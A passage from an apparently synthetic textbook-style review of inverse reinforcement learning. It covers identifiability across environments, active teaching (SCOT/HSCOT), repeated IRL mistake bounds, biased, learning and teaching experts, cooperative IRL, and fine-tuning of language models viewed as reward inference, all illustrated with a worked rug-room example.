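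The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations, because their score was based on the average size of the region they would leave, while the score for comparisons was based on the worst case. The rule still selected comparisons in the later rounds, which makes the result more convincing. The experiment treated all queries as equally demanding, although Jeon and colleagues point out that a learner could easily account for the expert's time.

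### A second layout

Even the complete ranking of the three original routes, with A first, C second and B last, sets no upper limit on ρ.

The rearranged room does set an upper limit on ρ. The detour there takes 10 steps and the crossing still takes 4, with 2 rug cells, so the expert's choice to cross shows that ρ is at most 3. Together with the comparison of B and C, this puts ρ between 2 and 3 and leaves a wedge of only 8 degrees. The second layout alone would not have been enough, since an expert who likes walking on the rug would also have crossed.

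Larian and colleagues prove more generally that a single environment can leave ambiguity that no amount of feedback from it removes. For each environment, they take the differences in feature counts between all pairs of possible trajectories, and then every combination of those differences. These combinations form a set, V₁ for the first environment and V₂ for the second. If V₂ contains a direction missing from V₁, some wrong reward function fits all the feedback available in the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

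In the proof, the weights of this wrong reward function are the true weights plus a multiple of a direction u at right angles to everything in V₁. Adding this multiple doesn't change the difference in reward between any two trajectories in the first environment, but it changes at least one such difference in the second, and a large enough multiple reverses the expert's preference.

For example, no feedback about the three routes can show whether the goal weight is 5 or 10, because all three reach the goal. In an environment where the expert can also stay at the start, a demonstration of the six-step route A would rule out a weight of 5.

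The upper limit on ρ is missing because the three routes only test whether avoiding a rug cell is worth one step or two, and the expert's choice shows that it is in both cases. The theorem doesn't explain the missing limit, since the original routes differ in both rug cells and steps, and their differences can be combined to reach every direction in the plane of those two weights. An environment can therefore contain all the relevant features without including the trade-off the learner needs to see.

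The layout can greatly affect how much demonstrations reveal about the reward, even when the features and the true reward stay the same. Larian and colleagues examined a pair of small grids in which every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but the reverse isn't true. A learner taught only in the first grid would do well in both, while one taught only in the second might fail in the first. They also calculated the feasible region for 200 random layouts of two rows and three columns, using all the optimal demonstrations in each. The region was a thin wedge for some layouts and much larger for others, typically those with more grey cells.

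### Choosing where and what to demonstrate

If some environments are much more informative than others, it makes sense to choose among them deliberately. Brown and Niekum had solved a simpler version of this problem, in which a teacher who knows the reward function looks for the smallest set of demonstrations in one environment that teaches it. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), computes the expert's policy and the constraints that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class, then removes the redundant constraints. Next, it generates possible demonstrations from each starting state and identifies which constraints each would supply. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing constraints, until none is missing.

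This is a set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Finding the exact minimum can take far too long, but the greedy method is fast and does reasonably well. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for demonstrations without errors. In coverage problems, this factor normally means that the greedy choice covers at least 63% as many constraints as the best choice of the same number of demonstrations.

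A learner can't use SCOT to choose its queries, because the algorithm takes the expert's reward function as input. SCOT can still serve as a benchmark for learners that choose their own queries. Brown and Niekum compared several such learners with SCOT on 100 random 10 by 10 grids with ten features. One queried the states where its prediction of the expert's action was least certain, and in the later rounds it did no better than a learner that queried states at random. Another queried the states where its current plan risked the largest loss and came close to SCOT's performance.

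Larian and colleagues extend this method to several environments and all four kinds of feedback. Their algorithm, HSCOT, first lists every distinct constraint that feedback in any training environment could supply. It then greedily selects environments until together they can supply the whole list. Within those environments, it greedily selects individual pieces of feedback until it has every constraint.

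They tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 environments. One set was 6 by 6 grids, and the other was grids with lava, where the true reward penalised distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to lava and, very slightly, each step. They held out 10 environments from each set for testing and ran the whole experiment ten times. A baseline used the same number of queries but drew them at random from all the training environments.

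On the held-out 6 by 6 grids, the rewards learned with HSCOT gave zero regret for every kind of feedback. On the held-out lava grids, regret was close to zero, while the random baseline left some regret in every case. HSCOT also needed fewer environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 ordinary grids and 5.5 lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for the baseline. Emergency stops required the most lava grids, 12 with HSCOT and 15 with the baseline.

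The way queries were chosen sometimes mattered more than the type of query. When the baseline chose queries at random on the lava grids, emergency stops led to less regret than comparisons, even though emergency stops do worst in the theory. The simulated expert tended to stop the robot just before it entered lava, and lava is the most important thing to learn about. Most comparisons gave little information because two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

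The regret results are more informative than the paper's other main measure, the share of all constraints that each method collected. HSCOT runs until it has collected every constraint, so its 100% was guaranteed. The baseline's share was low, but many of the constraints it missed may have been redundant. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing environments and how much from choosing feedback within them, because the baseline did both at random.

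These experiments use an idealised teacher that knows the true weights and the layout of every training environment and never makes a mistake. A person who knew the weights that precisely could write down the reward function instead of demonstrating it. Actions have predictable results in both the training and held-out grids, which come from the same source. Larian and colleagues leave continuous tasks and noisy human feedback to future work.

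An expert's mistakes could be especially harmful to a learner with a carefully minimised set of demonstrations. In the rug example, the upper limit on ρ depends on a single walk in the second layout. If the expert went round the rug on that walk out of habit, the learner would infer that ρ is at least 3. It would rule out the true value of 2.5, and none of its other evidence would contradict the error.

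Kim and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by setting a limit on how far each may fall short of the best possible reward. Each new demonstrator then either shrinks the feasible region or leaves it unchanged. They also prove that a group of demonstrators can approximately recover the region that a perfect expert would give, even if none is close to perfect, provided that the group covers enough of the environment. However, the method requires knowing how large each demonstrator's shortfall might be.

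The learner may also have to choose the environments without a teacher's help. Villin and colleagues study this case, and describe their algorithms as the first of this kind with guarantees on how many demonstrations the learner needs to infer a transferable reward.

### Limiting the number of surprises

Often nobody chooses the environments, and the learner must handle whatever tasks come up. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) ask how many mistakes such a learner can make. In their setting, a person's reward in each task has two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the learner, such as a reward for parking the car. The other is the same in every task and unknown to the learner, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. The learner proposes a policy for each new task. If the policy would lose more than a tolerance ε, the person is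 surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

Suppose the two layouts have narrowed ρ to between 1 and 3, and the learner plans with the middle value, 2. In the room where going round the rug takes 9 extra steps and avoids 4 rug cells, the learner proposes to cross. The expert goes round instead, so the learner can discard every value below 2, half of the range. If the learner had proposed the right route, there would have been no surprise, but it would have learned nothing.

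With d unknown weights, the algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights and plans with its centre. Each surprise gives a constraint that cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre. The algorithm discards the wrong half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other. The volume shrinks every time, but the weights very close to the true ones always survive, so the process can't go on forever. The number of surprises is at most

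2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

With rewards scaled between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this allows up to 48 surprises for two weights and just over 1,000 for ten, under the worst possible sequence of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d × log(1/ε) surprises.

The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the reward function. If every task takes place in the original rug room, the learner can copy route A forever without making a mistake or learning more about ρ. It can learn much faster if it sets the tasks. For example, it could offer the expert a bonus of 4 for taking route B in the original room. The expert would accept, since −9 + 4 is better than −6, and the learner could infer that ρ ≤ 3. If the learner chose each new bonus to halve the remaining range of ρ, ten demonstrations would reduce a range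 of 2 to about 0.002.

Amin and colleagues show that this kind of search works for many states at once. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the required accuracy but not on the number of states, because one demonstration of a complete policy gives a separate answer for each state. The method relies on being able to set any task, and on an expert who treats the bonus exactly like any other reward.

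Their main bound also assumes that the person demonstrates a whole policy, or at least how often it visits each state. A second version covers single trajectories, which the person starts from the state where the learner went wrong. A person who started from the beginning might never reach that state, and the demonstration would then give no information about the mistake. Because single trajectories can be unrepresentative, the learner waits for a batch of them before it updates its estimate. The bound on surprises is therefore higher, growing roughly with 1/ε².

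### Planning in the new environment

When a learner infers a reward function in one environment and plans with it in another, errors in the inferred reward can carry over into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of handling this. The sequential method estimates the reward from the expert's demonstrations, then plans in the new environment as if that estimate were correct. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, so the reward estimate for the first can still adjust to the second.

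If the learner fits the first environment's equations imperfectly, the sequential method passes the leftover error directly into the reward it uses for planning. The paper proves that the coupled method removes the main effect of this error, leaving only smaller, second-order effects. Neither method removes the error from having too little data on how actions change the state in the first environment.

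The paper tests both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. Patients respond differently in the new environment than in the old one. The learner had 25,000 simulated patient episodes from the new environment but as few as 2,500 from the one with expert demonstrations. With 2,500 expert episodes, the coupled method reduced the average squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7.

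The effect on decisions was much smaller, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. An error that shifts the value of every treatment in a state equally doesn't change which one looks best, so it doesn't change the planner's choice. The coupled method may therefore be most useful for predicting how well a policy will perform, for instance to decide whether it is good enough to use.

The main analysis assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Both methods also assume a reward for an anchor action, which in the sepsis test is giving no treatment. If that assumed reward were wrong, better estimation would only bring the learner closer to the wrong reward function.

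## Experts who are biased, still learning or trying to teach

A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes at random, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. Many human mistakes follow a pattern. One expert may always underestimate how long it takes to walk around the rug, and another may avoid the first step onto it without considering the rest of the walk. More demonstrations from such an expert don't average the mistake out, because they all contain it. The learner can correct for the mistake only if it has some information about how the expert plans.

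### Separating values from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show both what a person values and how they plan. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner has to work out both p and R from only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the environment and the whole policy.

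Even then, every reward function fits. For any R at all, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Here are four explanations of an expert who takes route A:

| What the expert values | How the expert plans |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the rug (ρ = 2.5) and short walks | Takes the best route |
| The exact opposite: rugs and long walks | Takes the worst route |
| One point for each action the expert in fact takes | Takes whatever pays most at once |
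| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

The second explanation is the most troubling. At ρ = 2.5, routes A, B and C have rewards of −6, −9 and −8. Reversing the reward function makes them 6, 9 and 8, and an expert who always picks the lowest number still takes A. The same is true in every other room, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by moving the furniture. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the weights both change sign, so their product stays the same. A learner that adopted the reversed reward function and planned well would cross the rug every time. By the expert's true reward function, it would lose 3, the most that anyone can lose in this room.

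Armstrong and Mindermann also give a lower bound on the worst-case loss of a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. Whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to the program for any explanation that fits gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the habit explanation or the one-point-per-action explanation, so these empty explanations are never much longer than the shortest one available. The reversed explanation needs only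 two more minus signs than the true one, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program, but only if they already knew the true explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help much either, because the learner could use the habit explanation in half of the states and the one-point explanation in the rest.

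Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for real people the true explanation is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this argument as a conjecture, and the tie between a reward function and its opposite doesn't depend on it.

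The problem also arises when someone else influences the person's behaviour. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert. Their purchases are equally consistent with liking the product and with being led by the advert to act against their own preferences.

### Adding assumptions or looking inside

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

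Earlier sections relied on two such assumptions. The first is that β is positive, meaning that the expert does better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the reversed reward function. The second is that the reward depends only on rug cells and steps, which excludes a reward of one point per action. Together they let the learner draw real conclusions about ρ, but those conclusions depend partly on the assumptions.

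Tests with a known reward function, like those Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate β, show how people plan only if people adopt the reward function they are given and pursue it as they would their own goals.

The learner could also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. These reward functions are exact opposites, but either could explain the call. A program for the first Alice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while a program for the second would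 estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. Someone who could read Alice's program could tell which reward function she had, but only if they knew what the program's variables stood for, and nobody knows that for a human brain.

### What a known bias reveals

A learner can also include a specific bias in its model of the expert. *Human irrationality* measured how much this helps. It used simulated people because nobody could check a reward function inferred from real people against the true one.

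A rational planner calculates the value of each state with the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of this formula at a time gives eight kinds of irrationality:

| Part changed | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Errs at random, as in the Boltzmann model |
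| The probabilities P | Misjudges how far events are under control, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward r | Feels large amounts less than in proportion, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| The sum of r and V | Cares mostly about the best moment and not about the total |
| The discounting | Is short-sighted, in one of three ways |

The first test used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. After 30 steps of behaviour, the learner identified the reward function better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of seven of the eight biases. The exception was distorted perception of rewards. Strong optimism was the most informative bias.

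In the rug room, a biased expert can reveal more about the reward function than a rational one. Suppose the expert either slightly dislikes the rug (ρ = 0.5) or slightly enjoys it (ρ = −0.5). A rational expert crosses the rug in both cases, because route B is the shortest and the rug matters little. An expert who looks only one step ahead steps onto the rug if ρ is −0.5 and avoids it if ρ is 0.5, so this expert's behaviour reveals which value is correct. Knowing the value makes no practical difference in this room, where crossing is best either way, but it would matter in a room with a wider rug.

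Short-sightedness had the same effect in a driving simulation. A car had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to identify the driver's reward function from four candidates.

| How many steps the driver looked ahead | Typical probability the learner gave to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

These figures are geometric averages calculated from the reported losses. Guessing among the four reward functions would give 25%. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

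All of this requires the learner to know the bias. A learner that assumed the usual Boltzmann model instead would in some cases have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. For example, an expert with ρ = 0.5 might decide whether to step onto the rug by looking one step ahead, and then follow the shorter way round. This expert takes route A every day. After ten days, a learner with the Boltzmann model and β = 1 would favour ρ = 2.5 over the true value by more than 130,000 to 1, and an eleventh walk would increase those odds.

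An approximate model of the bias was often good enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed random errors. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, such as planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply. But the learner needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations, but didn't test this on anyone.

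### How wrong the model of the expert can be

Since no model of human behaviour is exactly right, it would help to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. Write f for the learner's model of how a reward function leads to a policy, and g for the way the expert really behaves. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R_h that explains the expert's policy under its own model:

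f(R_h) = g(R*),

where R* is the expert's true reward function. The wrong model does no harm if R_h is always equivalent to R* for the purpose at hand, for example if both rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the expert behaves as the assumed kind of expert would behave with some equivalent reward function. (The condition also requires that the model would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct.)

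A learner that assumes β = 5 when the expert has β = 1 can still infer the right ρ of 2.5 if it is free to choose the scale of the weights. Only the product of β and the weights affects behaviour, so the learner settles on weights of (−0.5, −0.2). The same mistake led to a ρ of about 1.3 earlier because that learner had fixed the penalty for a step at 1 and so couldn't shrink both weights. A wrong β is harmless only if the candidate reward functions include one whose weights are scaled to compensate.

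A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. A learner that assumes γ = 1 can add a bonus of 30 for reaching the goal without affecting how well its reward function fits, because every route gains the full 30. If the expert's discount factor is 0.9, the bonus is worth 21.9 on route B and only 17.7 on the longer route A. That difference is enough to make B the best route even at ρ = 2.5. The expert's choices among these routes would not show the learner that the bonus matters.

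The 2022 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it can't separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading, because the weights (−0.025, −0.01) and (0.025, 0.01) are very close together yet rank all routes in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping, and then compare what is left. Their distance is 0 for two reward functions that rank all policies identically and 1 for a reward function and its opposite.

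They call a model ε-robust to a given error if the learner's reward function is guaranteed to lie within ε of the true one. They study perfect, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The rug room gives an idea of why. At β = 5, an expert with ρ = 2.5 and one with ρ = 50 behave differently on about one walk in 3.3 million, so an equally slight error in the model could lead the learner to infer one value instead of the other.

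These results concern guarantees, and a particular learner may do better than its guarantee, especially if good prior knowledge rules out the worst candidate reward functions. But reproducing the expert's behaviour almost perfectly does not guarantee that a learner's reward function is nearly right.

### Experts who are still learning

Most methods assume that the expert follows one policy throughout, but someone new to a task changes their behaviour as they learn how things work or what they like. Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such learners in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. The learners begin by expecting zero reward from every action, choose actions with the Boltzmann formula, and revise their expectations after each attempt.

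In the simplest example, a person can press one of two buttons. The first usually delivers an apple and the second a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps them. An experienced person who likes apples presses the first button more often. As swaps become more common, the choice of button affects the outcome less, and if the machine swaps half the time, the choice reveals nothing about which fruit the person prefers. A newcomer's first press is random, so it also reveals nothing. The second press does give evidence of the newcomer's preference, however often the machine swaps the fruit, because a newcomer tends to press the same button again after getting a fruit they like and to switch after getting one they don't.

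A newcomer can even reveal things that an experienced Boltzmann-rational expert never does. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour in an experienced expert, much as potential shaping does. After 500 demonstrations from the experienced expert, the observer had learned nothing about which reward function was right. The observer became practically certain of the right one by watching a newcomer with β = 5, because the newcomer reacted to individual rewards along the way.

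On a 5 by 5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, newcomers revealed more than experienced experts at β = 2 but less at β = 10. In small random environments, a single demonstration from a newcomer contained less information than one from an expert, but 200 from a newcomer together contained more than 200 from an expert. Giles and Chan explain that an experienced expert's demonstrations keep giving strong evidence about the same aspect of the reward function, while a newcomer's give weaker evidence about many different aspects.

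The observer has to assume correctly whether it is watching an expert or a newcomer. On the same grid at β = 2, the observer initially gave each reward function a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, the probability of the true one was still barely above 4% when the observer had mistaken a newcomer for an expert or an expert for a newcomer. Its assumption about how the newcomer learned didn't have to be exact. For one newcomer with a learning setting of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of the true reward function reached at least 20% when the observer assumed any setting from 0 to 0.8.

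In the rug room, an expert who took route B once and route A nine times gave an estimate of about 2.0 for ρ, regardless of the order of the walks. But if the expert crossed the rug on the first walk, they may have been finding out what it was like. In that case, the first walk is weak evidence about ρ, and the nine later walks deserve more weight. Giles and Chan found that the wrong assumption did the most damage in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. All their demonstrators were simulated, so we don't yet know how well these learning rules describe real beginners.

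### Doing without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling the expert's mistakes at all, and need only the upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall mentioned earlier. If demonstrator k has an allowance of ε_k, a reward function stays in the feasible region when

(the best achievable reward) − (demonstrator k's reward) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

It makes no difference whether a demonstrator loses reward through bias, inexperience or carelessness.

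A poor demonstrator can be as informative as a perfect one under this rule. Suppose somebody always takes route C, the long way round, and the learner knows that C is at most 2 worse than the best route. Route A beats C by exactly 2, which is within the limit. Route B must not beat C by more than 2 either, so −4 − 2ρ ≤ −6, which gives ρ ≥ 1. A perfect demonstration of route A leads to the same conclusion. If the limit were 3, the learner could infer only that ρ ≥ 0.5. No value of ρ would fit a limit of 1, because A beats C by 2.

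Kim and colleagues prove two such guarantees. In the first, the recovered region is nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like a perfect expert and their allowances are small. The second covers groups in which nobody is close to perfect. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator almost uses up their allowance under a correct reward function and would exceed it under the wrong one. In the example, the walker who takes route C is such a demonstrator. This walker loses exactly the permitted 2 under a correct reward function, such as ρ = 1.5, but would lose 3 under ρ = 0.5.

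To test this, they placed 20 portals on a 20 by 20 grid. Each demonstrator planned as if the only portals were the ones they knew. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The method picked the reward function in the feasible region that gave the demonstrators the largest lead over a poor policy. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward function, where 0 is ideal, averaged over 20 maps.

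| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible region | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible region | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive because none of its demonstrators was close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved in that series, since it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

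Setting the allowances still requires an assumption about the expert's rationality. If an expert with ρ = 2.5 takes route A, the reversed reward function implies a loss of 3, so any allowance below 3 excludes it. Armstrong and Mindermann say the learner can't do without this kind of normative assumption. An allowance that is too small can also exclude the true reward function. When nobody knows the right allowances, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the results perform. This check requires an independent way to recognise good performance.

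### Showing and doing

An expert may also depart from the best trajectory on purpose, to make a point to the learner. A cook who is teaching someone to prepare chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care, so that the student notices. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), model the difference in three steps. An expert who is merely doing the task chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from those actions. An expert who is showing the task anticipates this inference and favours trajectories that lead the observer to the right answer:

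P_showing(τ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | τ)^α,

where α sets how strongly the expert prefers the clearest demonstration.

In the rug room, the model makes the odd prediction that route C is as informative about ρ as route A. Suppose the observer considers only ρ = 2.5 and ρ = 0.5, equally likely at first, and β and α are both 1. If the true value is 2.5, seeing route A raises its probability to 76%. Seeing route C does the same, because an expert prefers A to C by two steps whatever ρ is. Seeing route B lowers it to 6%.

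| Route | Chance when doing | Chance when showing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 48% |
| B | 4% | 4% |
| C | 11% | 48% |

The expert who is trying to teach takes the needlessly long route as often as the best one. The formula for this expert's behavior does not directly penalize lost reward, so it suits situations where the teacher loses little by taking a detour.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In their first experiment, 59 participants moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal (the "doing" group). The others earned one if a partner who watched their moves did well, so they had a reason to show which goal they had in mind (the "showing" group). For two of the goals, approaching from one direction made the intention clearer. The showing group took that direction in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared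 with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group changed direction more often, perhaps to signal that they were aiming between the other two.

The second experiment, with 58 participants, used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and white tiles were always safe. People doing the task walked efficiently to the goal, while people showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth over the borders between safe colours. People showing the task revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing it. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

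A standard IRL algorithm that treated every demonstration as ordinary doing learned the tile values better from showing than from doing. This suggests that a learner can benefit from a teacher without having a model of teaching. However, the researchers required the algorithm to give coloured tiles a value of zero or less. Without that limit, it might well have given orange tiles a positive value because people walked back and forth on them.

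### Why a good teacher doesn't simply maximise reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that teaching follows from the expert's own interests. It describes a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains if the robot learns the reward function. In the version closest to inverse reinforcement learning, the human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

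In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who simply maximises reward makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The robot learns only which item the human prefers, so it makes 90 of that item.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Making two staples earns the human 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. Making one of each earns only 1, but it shows the robot that the two are worth about the same, so the robot makes 50 of each, which adds 50. The human gives up 0.02 in immediate reward and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. When the human and the robot play their best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who maximised immediate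 reward would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same benefit in a navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half of each game. The robot then inferred the reward function using maximum entropy IRL and acted alone from a random position. The reward-maximising human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. The instructive human chose a trajectory that earned a good reward and had feature counts close to those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. In one case, this human visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after reward-maximising ones, with either 3 or 10 features.

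The human also taught best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected near-perfect behaviour, many reward functions led it to expect the same trajectory, so the human couldn't show which was right. The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret each trajectory, whereas a person would have to guess.

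### Mistaking a lesson for a performance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to optimise their demonstrations for fast learning, which breaks the assumption that most IRL algorithms make. In the rug room, suppose a learner sees routes A and C equally often and mistakes an expert who is showing the task for one who is just doing it. If the learner can choose both weights, it concludes that steps carry no penalty, and it may later send someone on a very long detour around a small rug. If it fixes the step penalty at 1 and estimates β from how often C occurs relative to A, it concludes that β is 0. It then treats the expert's choices as random and discards the evidence about the rug that the expert was trying to make clear.

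A learner that expects to be taught can also draw unsupported conclusions from a demonstration that wasn't meant to teach. Suppose someone who is just doing the coloured-tile task walks straight to the goal over white tiles, with no purple tile on the way, and never considers whether purple is safe. The learner could reason that a teacher would have stepped on purple if it were safe, and infer that purple is dangerous.

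In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the two groups moved through the same grids and differed only in their instructions and in what earned them a bonus. People who collect demonstrations can therefore influence which kind they get, and can record what they asked for so that the learner uses the matching model.

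## Inferring rewards from demonstrations given to language models

An expert usually demonstrates a task to a language model by writing an answer to a prompt. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action adds the next token, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

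The implicit choice set is every text the expert could have written. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat a demonstration as a choice from this set, and they list as a limitation that their choice model assumes complete information about the set. No expert considers more than a tiny fraction of these texts, so the learner's assumed choice set is always far too large.

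Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text, adjusts a pretrained model to give a higher probability to each token of the expert's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning also learns a reward for every token. They assume a maximum causal entropy expert with β = 1 and no discounting, set the value of a finished answer to zero, and do not penalize large or complicated rewards.

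Their derivation starts from IQ-Learn, an earlier IRL method that searches over Q-values instead of rewards. The Q-values determine the value of each partial text, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The reward for a token is then Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding it. For one demonstrated answer, IQ-Learn maximises

Σ (Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) − V(s₀).

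The first part is the answer's total reward. V(s₀) is the logarithm of the sum over alternatives, which here are all possible answers to the prompt. The whole expression is therefore the log-probability of the expert's answer under the Boltzmann formula.

Each intermediate value is subtracted at one token, so we can regroup the terms and pair each Q(s_t, a_t) with V(s_t) instead of V(s_{t+1}). This leaves

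Σ (Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)) = Σ log π(a_t | s_t),

which is exactly what fine-tuning maximises. The sum over alternatives also becomes easy to handle. A language model makes its probabilities add up to 1 at every token, so the probabilities of all complete answers add up to 1 as well, and nobody has to list them.

To extract the reward, Li and colleagues use the same relation between policy and reward as Cao and colleagues, here with λ and γ both equal to 1:

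log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Anyone who can run the fine-tuned model can therefore read off a shaped version of the reward for any text.

### What the data determine about a token's reward

Suppose someone asks the expert how to cross the room with the rug, and the expert recommends routes A, B and C as often as a walker with ρ = 2.5 and β = 1 would take them. The expert answers "Walk round" (84%), "Walk across" (4%) or "Detour" (11%), where each word is one token. The last column shows an equally valid reward function, which adds 2 to the potential of the unfinished answer "Walk".

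| Token | Log-probability | Reward with a different potential |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | −0.12 | 1.88 |
| "round", after "Walk" | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| "across", after "Walk" | −3.05 | −5.05 |
| "Detour" | −2.17 | −2.17 |

Both columns give each answer the same total reward. If β is known, the data determine the differences between these totals, but how each total is divided among the tokens is a convention. For example, "Walk" has a slight penalty in one column and the highest reward in the other.

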